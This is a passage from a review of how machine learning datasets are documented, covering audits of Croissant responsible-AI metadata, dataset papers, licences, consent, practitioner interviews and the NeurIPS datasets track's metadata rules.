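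Contextual items were rare everywhere. Of the 38 datasets about people, two had any information about consent and one described how sensitive the data was. One dataset out of 100 had information about an ethical review. Hugging Face's template has headings for personal information, biases and limitations, but only three of the 25 Hugging Face datasets came with a warning about offensive content or bias.

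### What dataset papers contain

Papers that introduce datasets contain much more of this information. Arda and colleagues collected 602 such papers, mostly for datasets with many downloads on Hugging Face, and recorded which of 30 Croissant fields (10 core fields and the 20 RAI fields) each paper could fill. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, first extracted a value for every field. For 102 of the papers, at least three people from a group of 22 volunteers then checked each value against the paper. The other 500 papers have only the model's values.

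| Field | 102 papers checked by people | 500 papers read only by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 100% | 100% |
| Data collection | 100% | 99% |
| Limitations | 95% | 90% |
| Annotation method | 93% | 85% |
| Biases | 74% | 49% |
| Social impact | 66% | 42% |
| Labels per item | 57% | 41% |
| Maintenance plan | 51% | 35% |
| Annotator demographics | 43% | 30% |
| Annotation platform | 34% | 34% |
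| Personal or sensitive information | 30% | 26% |
| Collection period | 26% | 21% |
| Licence (core field) | 24% | 19% |
| Missing data | 13% | 5% |
| Filling in of missing values | 4% | 2% |

In the checked papers, average coverage was 88% for the core fields and 64% for the RAI fields, a much smaller gap than in the files that platforms generate. So for datasets with a paper, much of the contextual information exists in prose, but nobody has copied it into the metadata.

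The fields at the top of the table describe what a dataset is for and how the researchers made it, which readers would expect any paper about a dataset to explain. Coverage is lower for details that somebody has to record during the project, such as dates and annotators' backgrounds.

The percentages are probably too high, for several reasons. One relevant sentence is enough for a field to count as filled. The volunteers saw the model's answer before they judged it, which may have made them more likely to accept it. The unchecked figures may be too high for some fields because models tend to supply values that the paper doesn't contain. Most importantly, the sample consists of popular datasets with papers, and many datasets have no paper. Within the sample, papers on question-answering benchmarks filled 21 of the 30 fields on average, while those on robotics datasets filled about 18.

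Two other groups examined papers from the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) covers all the papers from 2021 and 2022 that presented a dataset and 80 of the 193 from 2023, for a total of 238. Only 96 (40%) discussed ethics, potential harms or broader impacts. These discussions were mostly about removing personal details such as faces and licence plates, samples drawn from a single place or group, and possible misuse. Few addressed what a dataset's makers owe the people in it.

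Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, used a language model to analyse 232 papers from the same three years. They compared these with 4,041 papers from *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*, two journals that publish dataset descriptions from all fields of science.

| Information | NeurIPS track | Scientific journals |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use or generalisation | 65% | 8% |
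| Social concerns (only datasets about people) | 58% | 12% |
| Maintenance policy | 54% | 0.4% |
| Profile of the people who collected the data | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| Profile of the annotators (only annotated datasets) | 2.2% | 3.6% |

The NeurIPS track encourages authors to attach documentation based on schemes such as datasheets, and 91% of the papers included it. This probably accounts for much of the difference in the upper rows, although researchers who publish there are also likely to know the schemes already. The lower rows are more surprising because datasheets include a question about who collected the data, yet even authors who followed this kind of scheme rarely described these people.

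Limits on use appeared in 12% of the papers in *Scientific Data* but in under 1% of those in *Data in Brief*. *Scientific Data* recommends a "Usage Notes" section, and 61% of its papers that stated limits had relevant passages there.

### Why estimates for licences range from 24% to 87%

The audits give very different figures for licences, supposedly one of the simpler fields. Arda and colleagues found a licence in 24% of the papers they checked, and Rondina and colleagues found one on 79% of hosting pages. Wu and colleagues found one for between 85% and 87% of their 238 papers. The range is due to a discrepancy in their paper, where the number of papers for which they could not find a licence is 36 in the text and 30 in a table.

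These figures mostly reflect where the researchers looked. Arda and colleagues counted only what was in the paper itself, so they ignored licences named only on the dataset card. Wu and colleagues also searched supplementary files and hosting sites. They found the licence in the main text of 23% of papers, close to the 24% in *CroissantMiner*, and in the appendix or supplementary material of 67%. A program that reads only papers would therefore report many datasets as unlicensed when their terms are on another page. Someone writing metadata for an older dataset would also miss those terms by reading only the paper, and the other page may have disappeared. Wu and colleagues already found dead links, though their oldest papers were only about three years old.

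A dataset can have a licence and still leave it unclear what users may do. At least 34 of the NeurIPS papers used the MIT or Apache licence. Both are software licences, and some legal scholars question whether they suit data. Other authors put a new licence on material that belonged to other people. MineDojo, for example, combines YouTube videos, Reddit posts and pages from a Minecraft wiki, each with its own terms. The makers of another dataset gathered images from Flickr and other sites, could not identify all the copyright holders, and decided not to license the collection. An audit that counts filled fields would score MineDojo higher, although the other dataset's empty licence field may describe the legal position more accurately.

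The Data Provenance Initiative, a project that traces where AI datasets come from, published a large audit of licences in 2023. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) cites this audit and a later one from the same project as evidence that stated licences are often inconsistent and often fail to comply with the licences of the sources. To detect this, somebody has to trace a dataset back through all the data its makers took from other datasets. More than half of the NeurIPS papers reused data, and Wu and colleagues often could not tell how the researchers had obtained or filtered it. A completed licence field in a Croissant file can therefore repeat a mistake made two or three datasets earlier.

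### Consent, pay and the people behind the data

Hutiri and colleagues, all at Sony AI, designed a more detailed test for ethical information. Their Trustworthy and Ethical Dataset Indicators (TEDI) are 143 questions about a dataset's documentation, such as whether it mentions that participants consented, that they could withdraw consent later, or that annotators were paid for training time. The possible answers are "not applicable", "no", "yes", and "yes" with evidence or a justification. A "yes" means only that the documentation mentions the point, not that the consent, for example, was adequate.

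The researchers applied the test to 114 datasets that contain human voices, including speech recordings and videos. Most had at least ten citations, and the researchers added some newer or less documented ones by hand. Privacy information is more important for these datasets than for most, because a voice can reveal a person's identity, health and emotional state. The researchers looked for answers in papers, datasheets, websites and blog posts. They grouped the 143 questions into broader categories and gave a dataset credit for a whole category if they found an answer to any question in it. For example, a "yes" to one of the nine questions on consent was enough for credit in that category.

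Even with such lenient scoring, licensing and ownership was the only ethical category that more than half of the datasets covered. The datasets covered technical information better, and nearly all of them came with some evaluation of how well they worked for a task.

The results depended heavily on how the data was obtained. Just over half of the crowdsourced datasets mentioned whether participants were compensated, and more than half of those that researchers recorded directly had some information on which groups of people they represented. Datasets scraped from the web or derived from earlier datasets almost never mentioned privacy or consent. These two methods supplied the main material for 55% of the collection, and scraping dominated among datasets with more than 1,000 hours of recordings.

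This suggests that better forms would help less with scraped data than with other kinds. Researchers who record volunteers in a laboratory normally have to arrange consent, so they have a consent process to document. Those who download thousands of videos usually have no contact with the speakers. They could still usefully state that they did not ask for consent, but few do.

Documentation of the workers who label data is hard to measure because researchers disagree about what counts. Annotator demographics had a value in 43% of the checked *CroissantMiner* papers, but Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found a profile of the annotators in only 2.2% of NeurIPS papers. The samples and methods differ, but the results probably also depend on how much detail was needed to count annotators as documented. For MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, the human-checked value in *CroissantMiner* is "Graduate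 and undergraduate students". This fills the field but gives none of the details Bender and Friedman asked for, such as gender or native language.

*Right the Docs* (Reid and Williams, 2023) examined the documentation of nine voice datasets, including Mozilla's Common Voice and LibriSpeech, and found that readers could not easily compare them. Someone who wants a balance of accents or genders may therefore find some relevant information for every dataset and still be unable to choose between them.

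### What a filled or empty field means

Most audits record only whether information is present. An empty field can mean that nobody knows the answer, that the question does not apply, or that the dataset's creators knew the answer and did not write it down. More effort by the creators would have been enough to fill the field only in the last case.

Some fields are empty because they don't apply to the dataset. Only 34% of the papers in *CroissantMiner* named an annotation platform, but many datasets have no crowdsourced labels and thus no platform to name. Wu and colleagues considered only the 41 papers that used crowdworkers, and 28 of them (68%) named the platform. The remaining third is a real gap, but half the size that the first figure suggests. The 4% for filling in missing values is probably low for the same reason, since many collections of images or text have no missing values.

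The way an audit records negative answers can greatly change its results. In *CroissantMiner*, the core field for "live" datasets had a value for 100% of the papers that volunteers checked and 8% of the others. This gap is larger than the real difference between the two groups, because the volunteers had instructions to answer yes or no for every paper, while the model filled in the field only when a paper mentioned updates. Coverage of personal information could shift similarly if auditors recorded "none" for datasets such as computer-generated shapes.

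Some audits handle inapplicable questions better than others. Rondina and colleagues left questions about consent out of the score for datasets that do not concern people. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues did the same for social concerns, assessing them for only 16.5% of the journal papers. Neither approach can determine whether a field is empty through ignorance or neglect, because that would require asking the dataset's makers.

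Filled fields can also be wrong. In the *CroissantMiner* study, volunteers' agreement on a dataset's publisher was slightly worse than chance. Some named the hosting site, some the conference and some the authors' university. Any of these answers counts as a filled field, but software that groups datasets by publisher would produce meaningless groups. Metadata can be incomplete even when authors have a strong incentive to provide it. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found that fewer papers listed their research funding in their metadata than in their acknowledgements.

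Almost all of these results are affected by a preference for popular datasets. Rondina and colleagues chose the most popular datasets on each platform, Arda and colleagues favoured those with many downloads, and Hutiri and colleagues used citations. This is reasonable for estimating what a typical user sees, since a few datasets account for most use, but misleading for estimating how much work it would take to document a whole platform. Yang and colleagues, the only ones here to cover a whole platform, found that more than two thirds of its datasets had no description.

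### Older and newer datasets

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues offer the longest comparison over time, examining journal papers from 2015 to June 2023. The share of papers that state the limits of their data rose from 3.3% in 2016 to 12.4% in 2022. Among annotated datasets, the share with a profile of the annotators rose from 1.5% in 2015 to 9.8% in 2023. Profiles of the people who collected the data stayed at around 4%. Newer datasets are somewhat better documented, but about nine in ten papers still lacked these details at the end of the period.

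The record for machine learning itself is shorter and shows no steady improvement. Wu and colleagues found datasheets with 48% of the NeurIPS papers from 2021, 62% of those from 2022 and 53% of those from 2023. They searched only the submitted material, so they may have missed datasheets on hosting sites, and the 2023 figure comes from a sample. Both series end before Croissant's release in 2024, so they cannot show whether it made a difference.

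The platform comparison by Rondina and colleagues also shows a contrast in age, though less clearly. All 25 datasets from Hugging Face had received some update to their data or documentation since the start of 2021, and none of the 50 from OpenML and UCI had. The Hugging Face datasets had the most complete documentation on average and the UCI datasets the least, but the differences were small and may owe more to the platforms' templates than to age. Many people continued to use the older datasets, but this did not lead anyone to update their documentation.

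*VIDS* (Muthu and Shalen, 2026) proposes a standard for medical imaging datasets and scores four well-known collections on 22 requirements. All four predate the standard.

| Dataset | Contents | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| BraTS | Brain scans with outlined tumours | 39% |
| Medical Segmentation Decathlon | Scans for ten different tasks | 30% |
| LIDC-IDRI | Chest scans with marked nodules | 27% |
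| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 20% |

The overall scores are a weak measure of quality because Muthu and Shalen scored the datasets against their own proposal. Earlier datasets could have met some of its requirements, such as a special marker file, only by accident. Muthu and Shalen also gave only half a point for information that was in a paper but not in a structured file.

Provenance was the weakest category. It covers who made each annotation, their qualifications, the software they used, the date, and whether anyone reviewed it. The four datasets met 8% of these requirements on average, and CheXpert and the Decathlon met none. The original LIDC-IDRI publication explains how four radiologists marked each scan, so an outsider can still document the procedure. But the project removed the radiologists' identities before releasing the data, and it published no dates or software for individual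 annotations. Anyone working only from the published material would have to leave those fields empty.

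## Interviews, user experiments and reviews: why people leave the fields empty

To find out why people leave fields empty, researchers have to ask them or watch them work. Heger, Marquis and colleagues did this with 14 people at a large international technology company for *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022).

### What happened when practitioners tried a datasheet

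The participants came from four teams and included data scientists, software engineers and researchers. The study's researchers interviewed each participant about their current habits, then sent them the 51 datasheet questions in a 15-page Word document with a well-written example. They asked participants to answer the questions for a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them again afterwards. All 28 interviews took place in the summer of 2020. Two of the study's researchers, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, had also co-written *Datasheets for Datasets*, so any criticism of the questions comes partly from the people who designed them.

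Participants did not connect the questions with responsible AI until the interviewers prompted them, in some cases more than once. Even a participant trained as their team's responsible-AI contact listed other benefits first. Participants mainly wanted to know whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset, and thought less about whether they should. When asked which tasks the dataset was unsuitable for, five gave some version of "no", and others mentioned only legal or policy restrictions. One participant found a question about harm in future uses "too broad", and another objected that they "cannot predict the future". The RAI fields on intended uses, limitations and social impact cover similar topics, so people filling in a Croissant file may well react the same way.

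Participants also found it hard to write for outsiders. Many left technical terms and internal tools unexplained. One said their team had never thought of documenting its dataset so that others could understand it without asking. Most people answered the first part of a question and ignored the request for details that followed. Only one of the 11 completed datasheets that the researchers analysed had consistently detailed answers.

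Some participants did not know the answers. Those who trained models on finished datasets often could not say how or when their colleagues had collected the data, while engineers closer to the source struggled with questions about labelling. They often left these questions blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one participant asked a colleague for help. So some answers were missing even though somebody at the company probably knew them.

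Heger and colleagues warn against treating their study as a test of datasheets. They gave every participant the full list of questions, which Gebru and colleagues recommend adapting, and left out the guidance on when to answer each one. Ten participants chose datasets that grow continuously, which datasheets were not designed for. Twelve chose datasets that would stay inside the company, and people may document a dataset more carefully when they plan to publish it. The two participants who planned to publish theirs liked the questions about maintenance, which most of the others considered irrelevant.

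The study ends with seven design requirements for future documentation schemes.

| Requirement | What it could mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Make the connection to responsible AI explicit | If a dataset records race or gender, the form links to methods for checking whether a model works equally well for each group |
| Make documentation practical | A completed form speeds up internal approval |
| Adapt it to the context | The form skips questions that earlier answers have made irrelevant |
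| Automate simple tasks but not responsibility | Software fills in facts and approvals, and people make the judgements |
| Clarify who the readers are | Instructions tell authors to write for people who have never seen the dataset |
| Standardise and centralise | All documentation is in one searchable place |
| Build it into existing tools | Reminders appear at the stage of the work when the author knows the answer |

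Croissant and the hosting platforms have since met several of these requirements for the core fields, which are standardised, searchable and mostly filled in automatically. The RAI fields also have a standard format, but the 2024 specification does not explain how a given bias could cause harm or which fields an author can skip. The NeurIPS editor comes closer to meeting the requirements because it gives examples of good answers. The core fields are full and the RAI fields empty, which fits the study's diagnosis but only weakly supports it, since software can compute many core fields regardless of what dataset authors think of them.

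### Newer and older studies of practitioners

The participants' lack of awareness may be less common today. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published from 2019 to August 2025. It found that awareness of responsible AI has grown and that responsible AI has become a more routine part of work at companies. Practitioners still often lack training, organisational support and tools that suit their products.

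This literature relies largely on what people say about their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. About 80% included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. The research community is also small. Wallach and Vaughan also co-wrote this review, and all nine reviewers had published studies that qualified for inclusion.

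Dataset users sometimes want something other than more documentation. *SIEVE* (2025), which proposes certificates that a program can verify for datasets of computer code, includes interviews with 15 software engineering researchers and three AI engineers about quality problems. The paper argues that standards such as Croissant's RAI extension are settling where information should go, but it reports finding no measured evidence of the quality of code datasets. The proposed certificates could help with errors and duplicates in code, but not with questions such as why somebody collected it.

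*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil society organisation, reviews 37 proposals for documenting data, models and systems, along with 22 papers that contain evidence about their use. Winecoff and Bogen chose the papers for relevance instead of searching systematically. They found that people who are short of time copy passages from the documentation of other systems, as MLCommons did in its example for ROOTS. Some practitioners misunderstand how bias could affect their work and wrongly state that it is not a concern, so the field is filled in but false. People also forget what they did not write down during a project, so reconstructing it later is slow and error-prone. This makes older datasets hard to document even when their makers are willing to help.

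The earlier studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate Croissant and today's language models can do some of the automatic work that participants wished for. They include the work of Heger and colleagues and that of Chang and Custis (2022), who interviewed 24 practitioners for *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*. Another study, cited by Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, interviewed 45 practitioners in 28 organisations and found the documentation of public datasets "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data". Complaints about rewards and responsibility do not depend on the technology, however, and the later reviews still contain them.

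### The 2026 review and its case for institutional remedies

*From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) looks for causes of slow adoption in the documentation tools themselves. The researchers searched academic databases and the web in February 2025, screened 1,582 items and kept 59 publications. Of these, 51 proposed a tool, which could be software, a question list or a metadata format, and eight evaluated one. The researchers identified four patterns that they think hinder adoption.

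**Unclear value.** The designers of documentation tools agree that documentation should make AI more transparent, but not on how. Some want dataset creators to reflect on their choices, others want users to be able to scrutinise the data, and others want to repair the records of datasets already in circulation. These aims require different designs, since prompting reflection takes open questions before anyone collects data, while repairing records takes facts that software can extract afterwards. Few of the original proposals had evidence that they achieved their aim. Croissant's RAI extension combines these aims by putting fields from documents partly meant to prompt reflection into a format that software can read.

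Most of the tools are meant for any field and any organisation, so users have to work out how a general question applies to their own data. Thirty of the 51 proposals did not mention involving the people who would use them, and only two both asked for users' views and incorporated them.

Documenting a dataset takes unacknowledged labour beyond writing. Somebody may need access to personnel records to state what annotators earned. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues note that Croissant's RAI vocabulary includes fields for details of annotators and their instructions, on the assumption that an institution has kept them. To answer other questions, authors with technical training have to predict cultural or social harm. Automation often shifts this labour, for example to people who have to check a language model's answers.

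Many designers of documentation tools hope that someone else will later fit those tools into everyday work. Exceptions include one project connected to ethics board review and another connected to the infrastructure of a machine learning conference.

From this, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues conclude that individuals cannot solve the problem. An engineer can't make the personnel department release pay records, can't give themselves a week to write, and may risk their job by pressing an ethical objection. The review therefore recommends that human-computer interaction researchers pause designing new tools and study how institutions could agree on what documentation is for and support the work.

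The review can't establish that the four patterns cause low adoption. It is based on publications about tools, not interviews with practitioners. It also excludes private company tools and doesn't compare successful tools with unsuccessful ones. Datasheets are among the best-known proposals even though they are general-purpose documents that leave much of the adaptation to users, so this feature alone doesn't prevent a tool from spreading. The recommended pause is also in tension with Bhat and colleagues' finding, described below, that a better tool can change what people write.

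The audits provide some independent support for the institutional argument, since the organisation around a dataset seems to matter more than the conscientiousness of its makers. OpenML's pages all had licences because the site has a place for them. Voice datasets came with more ethical information when researchers recorded volunteers, usually under an institution's consent procedures, than when they scraped the data.

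But institutions get the information they want, which may not be what outsiders need. Heger and colleagues' participants worked for a company with a privacy review and concentrated on approved uses. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study of an organisation that recorded race in fixed, mutually exclusive categories even though its workers knew that racial identity was complex, because business demands largely determined how it documented data. An institutional remedy would therefore need someone, such as a funder, publisher or regulator, to ask specifically for the responsible-AI information.

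Older datasets may no longer have an institution that can get them documented. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, point out that maintenance falls almost entirely on a dataset's creators, although students graduate, researchers move on and grants end. A university that starts rewarding documentation today gives someone who left in 2014 little reason to document an old dataset. A hosting platform or library would have to take over the work for such datasets.

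### Whether documentation helps its readers

All these efforts assume that documentation helps the people who read it. Karen Boyd tested this in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021). Boyd gave data scientists and machine learning engineers a dataset and a hypothetical use for it, and had them think aloud as they worked. Some also received a datasheet that Boyd had written. According to Heger and colleagues, those with the datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often.

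Winecoff and Bogen also report less encouraging results from the same experiment. Participants without the datasheet often recognised similar problems once the researcher prompted them, and both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a plan of action. The datasheet may therefore have helped partly by reminding participants what to look for, which a short checklist could do with less effort. But a checklist doesn't contain facts about the dataset, so someone who already knows to ask about annotators still needs a document to find out that they all lived in one country.

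Also, a researcher wrote the datasheet for Boyd's experiment, whereas most of the datasheets in Heger and colleagues' study were terse and incomplete. The experiment is good evidence that a careful datasheet can help people notice problems. It provides little evidence about the effect of a typical dataset card, and a hypothetical scenario can't establish whether anyone would reject a dataset their project depended on.

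In later work, Bhat and colleagues studied how people write documentation for models. They built DocML, an add-on for the notebook software in which many data scientists write code. It prompts users to complete a model card, which is similar to a datasheet but describes a model. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, those who had the tool considered ethical concerns and the model's context more deliberately. This supports building documentation into existing tools, but the study did not cover datasets, the sample was small, and the researchers did not follow people through a real project.

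Readers also differ in what they need and understand, so a field that seems useless to one group may be essential to another. Winecoff and Bogen cite a study in which many non-technical practitioners could not identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation. In another study, on health datasets, machine learning experts looked first at what the data contained, while healthcare experts focused on diagnoses and data collection.

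More recent studies have looked at particular kinds of information. *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025) concerns people who analyse Wikipedia data to which the publisher has added random noise to protect privacy. For the study, researchers interviewed five experts about what the documentation should contain, including how to convey uncertainty and which misuses to prevent. Helping readers analyse the data correctly is a more concrete goal than general transparency, and it is easier to test because researchers can check the readers' analyses.

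Good documentation of a whole dataset can lead readers to trust parts of it too much. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) discusses XTREMESPEECH, which covers four countries and has an exemplary data statement for the whole collection. The reliability score for its Kenyan labels was only 0.13, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Most RAI fields also describe a dataset as a whole, so filling them all in would not remove this risk.

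Many people do not read documentation closely. One participant in Heger and colleagues' study said that most coworkers glance at the team's wiki page and then arrange a meeting to ask questions. This is sensible when the author works nearby, but it gives the author less reason to write good documentation. Users of an older public dataset often have nobody to ask, so they may value documentation more than these company studies suggest.

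### Costs to the writer and benefits to the user

A common explanation for the empty fields is that the people who would fill them in are not the ones who benefit. Winecoff and Bogen found support for this in the studies they reviewed, and most of Heger and colleagues' participants judged the questions by their own needs. The harm from poor records appears later. Arda and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 92% of AI practitioners had experienced "data cascades", problems that begin with poor data practices and cause further problems downstream.

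Writers also gain something from documentation. One participant described its purpose as "Keep me out of trouble and keep me from being interrupted." Another team started writing its own short datasheets after it developed a model with a dataset of unknown origin. Effort alone also can't explain why metadata leaves out limitations that authors have already described in their papers, since copying the text would take minutes.

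The best reply is that how much documentation benefits its writer depends on the field. A clear description of columns prevents interruptions and a record of provenance prevents trouble, but a statement about social impact does neither. A paragraph on limitations may satisfy reviewers when it is in a paper, but has so far brought its author little when it is in a metadata file. This version of the explanation fits well with the pattern of core fields being filled in and responsible-AI fields being left empty.

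A team also gains little from adding structured metadata to its dataset until many others do the same and somebody builds a search tool. Yoo and colleagues found 647 papers that introduce real-world driving datasets. These datasets lack structured metadata, so researchers cannot easily search them for, say, night-time driving in a certain region.

### Careers that do not reward the work

One of Heger and colleagues' participants gave a career reason: "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." Winecoff and Bogen likewise report that practitioners see documentation as less relevant to promotion than development work, and that organisations rarely prioritise it unless a regulation or client requires it. *On the missing data layer and a potential solution* (2026), which describes a hub for Latin American datasets, proposes that funders require researchers to publish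 datasets and that universities count datasets towards promotion, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows the right incentives.

*Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (Švábenský, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that sharing research data brings about 25% more citations. But that estimate is for sharing data, which people can do without documenting it well. The average also hides large differences between datasets. Yoo and colleagues found that a few driving datasets receive the overwhelming majority of citations, while hundreds receive few or none, so the maker of an obscure dataset can't expect much recognition for documenting it.

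Data journals are a more serious problem for the career explanation. Authors in *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief* receive career credit for describing a dataset, yet few state limits on its use or describe the annotators. One possible reply is that authors get the credit whether or not they include these details. If so, general credit for datasets would change little, and funders and journals would have to reward the specific information they want.

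### Too many formats

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues reviewed 51 tools, 31 of them from 2022 to 2024. The large number supports the view that competing formats hold back adoption, because authors have to choose among them and software developers can't support them all. Users are affected too. Without shared standards, for example, two datasets of transcribed Spanish may have incompatible labels, licences and levels of quality, according to the Latin American paper.

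Everyone who writes a dataset card on Hugging Face sees the same template, but few fill in its section on social impact, biases and limitations. Competition between formats can't explain why people fill in some fields of a format and skip others. Croissant's responsible-AI extension has since merged much of the earlier work into one vocabulary, and its fields are still mostly empty.

Supporters of the explanation can answer that the merger is incomplete. *Croissant Baker* (2026), a tool that generates Croissant files on a user's own computer, still recommends datasheets and data cards because Croissant does not describe how people collected the data. That is true of the core format, but the RAI extension has a field for this. If developers of Croissant tools leave contextual information to another document, many authors will probably do the same. However, if the schemes were merged completely,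 a single form would contain questions that are irrelevant to some authors. Winecoff and Bogen note that the origin of health data can determine where it applies, whereas the origin of code may matter much less.

### Vague questions

Participants in Heger and colleagues' study did not know how much detail to give, what counted as a dataset or how to answer questions about data that changes every day. Winecoff and Bogen found similar uncertainty in other studies, where people relied on existing examples even when these did not fit. Some of Croissant's definitions, such as the one for data manipulation, are also unclear.

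Vague wording is probably not the main reason fields are left empty. In the papers that people checked for *CroissantMiner*, precise questions often had fewer answers than broad ones. All of the papers included intended uses, which is a broad question, but only a minority included the collection period, which needs just two dates. Vague questions seem to produce weak answers more than missing ones, as when participants replied "no" to the question on unsuitable tasks. Clearer wording would thus improve the answers people give, but it would not help someone who never recorded the dates.

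### Legal and reputational risk

People may leave fields empty because honest answers can be damaging. A company that writes "no consent" in a public file has created evidence for a lawsuit or a news story, and Gebru and colleagues acknowledged the legal risk. But this explanation has the least direct support. Winecoff and Bogen offer it only as a plausible reason why practitioners might not record ethical problems they have noticed. The studies they cite have better evidence for other motives, such as feeling unqualified to speculate about harm.

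Heger and colleagues' participants mostly saw documentation as protection. One hoped that datasheets would make engineers less afraid of a disciplinary committee if they made a mistake, and participants wanted more questions about liability. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) argues that, at least for models, a lack of ethical documentation can attract legal scrutiny.

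These points are inconclusive because internal and public records carry different risks. A datasheet kept inside a company can protect an engineer from their employer, but publishing it can expose the employer to outside scrutiny. Twelve of the 14 participants were describing internal datasets, so the study was unlikely to detect a fear of publication. Companies with the most to hide are also unlikely to let researchers interview their staff.

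The audits allow a rough check of whether fear is the main cause. If it were, authors would leave sensitive fields empty much more often than harmless ones. But the papers checked for *CroissantMiner* gave information on personal or sensitive content slightly more often than they gave the collection period. A collection date carries little legal risk, so most of these gaps must have other causes. Fear may still explain why the makers of scraped voice datasets almost never mention consent, but they may also have left it out because they never asked for it. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking dataset makers the same questions twice, once in confidence and once for publication, and comparing the answers.

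## What happened when metadata became compulsory

Most authors gain little from filling in the RAI fields, but a conference can make acceptance depend on it. In its track for dataset papers, NeurIPS encouraged authors to submit Croissant files in 2024, required the core fields in 2025 and added a minimal set of RAI fields in 2026. These changes allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The European Union and California now also require companies to publish summaries of the data they used to train their AI models, and both laws apply to some models that were already in use.

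### The NeurIPS rules of 2024 and 2025

In 2024 the track's organisers recommended datasheets, nutrition labels, data statements and data cards, and encouraged authors to add a Croissant file. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*, recall that the tools were still at an early stage and that many authors found the process burdensome. The organisers made Croissant compulsory in 2025, arguing that the main hosting platforms now generated the files automatically. They also wanted to help reviewers, who had no consistent way to judge dataset quality.

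According to NeurIPS's *Instruction Guide* for 2025, researchers submitting a new dataset had to provide a working link to the data, a Croissant file and confirmation that they had checked the file with an online validator. The organisers could reject a submission without review if the file was invalid or the data inaccessible. If a paper was accepted, the researchers had to make the dataset public by the deadline for the final version, or the conference could remove the paper from its proceedings.

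If Croissant could not handle a file type, authors could describe the dataset and its files but leave out the records. NeurIPS also said in its FAQ that authors who only used existing public datasets did not have to host or describe them. The 2025 rules therefore produced no metadata for older datasets, even when a new benchmark depended on them.

### The results for 2025

The track received 1,995 submissions in 2025, up from 1,820 the year before. More than 80% of the accepted papers used one of the four platforms that NeurIPS recommends, and 13% used their own hosting. NeurIPS reported that most accepted papers included the required metadata, but that the initial submissions had gaps.

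| Core field | Missing from |
|---|---|
| Licence | 11.9% |
| Description | 4.9% |
| Web address | 3.5% |
| Name | under 1% |

Use of the RAI fields, which were still optional, "remained minimal". NeurIPS gave no percentage.

This contrast within a single year is more informative than the comparison between years. The same authors submitted the same files by the same deadline, and they mostly completed the compulsory fields and ignored the optional ones. General attitudes to documentation can't explain that difference, but automation might, because the platforms generated the core fields and left the RAI fields empty. Authors who hosted their own data had to produce the whole file themselves, so their results could help to separate the effect of the rule from that of automation. If their core fields were as complete as everyone else's, the rule would be the main explanation. NeurIPS did not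 report their results separately.

Judging by licences, the rule seems mainly to have changed where authors put information. About 88% of initial submissions in 2025 had a licence in the metadata. Wu and colleagues found licences for a similar share of the track's papers from 2021 to 2023, but only by searching well beyond the main text. A program can now read the licence from a fixed field. The comparison is rough because Wu and colleagues studied published papers, while the 2025 figure covers initial submissions, and some authors may have added a licence later.

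After announcing its decisions, NeurIPS surveyed the track's participants anonymously and received answers from 851 authors and 155 reviewers. Of the authors, 82% said hosting went smoothly and 16% reported difficulties. The problems mostly involved datasets of a terabyte or more, platform limits, and instability close to the deadline. Automatic generation of the Croissant file also failed for some authors with complex datasets.

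A majority of authors, 63%, rated the hosting and metadata requirements as effective or very effective in improving quality standards, and 16% were neutral. A smaller majority, 58%, thought the requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, while 15% saw little effect. These ratings mostly concern fields that a platform filled in for the authors, so they are a poor guide to how authors would feel about writing several paragraphs on bias and social impact.

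Of the reviewers who answered a survey, 77% found the datasets easy to access and 69% found the new automatic metadata reports useful. But 11% never looked at the datasets and judged them from the papers alone, so they couldn't tell whether the metadata was accurate. The share among all reviewers could well be higher, since fewer than 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers responded and those who did were probably more conscientious than average.

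### The minimal RAI set of 2026

NeurIPS responded to the low use of the RAI fields by making some of them compulsory. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced eight items in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*. They had drawn up the items with the team that develops the RAI extension.

| Item | Field | What authors should state |
|---|---|---|
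| Limitations | `rai:dataLimitations` | Gaps, quality problems and uses they advise against |
| Biases | `rai:dataBiases` | Which groups or situations the data over- or under-represents, and how this may affect models |
| Personal or sensitive information | `rai:personalSensitiveInformation` | Details such as gender, age, health, religion or politics |
| Use cases | `rai:dataUseCases` | What the data should measure, evidence that it does, and the uses this evidence supports |
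| Social impact | `rai:dataSocialImpact` | Possible benefits and harms, and any steps to reduce the harms |
| Synthetic data | `rai:hasSyntheticData` | Yes or no |
| Source datasets | `prov:wasDerivedFrom` | Links to the datasets from which this one derives |
| Provenance activities | `prov:wasGeneratedBy` | How people or software collected, processed and labelled the data |

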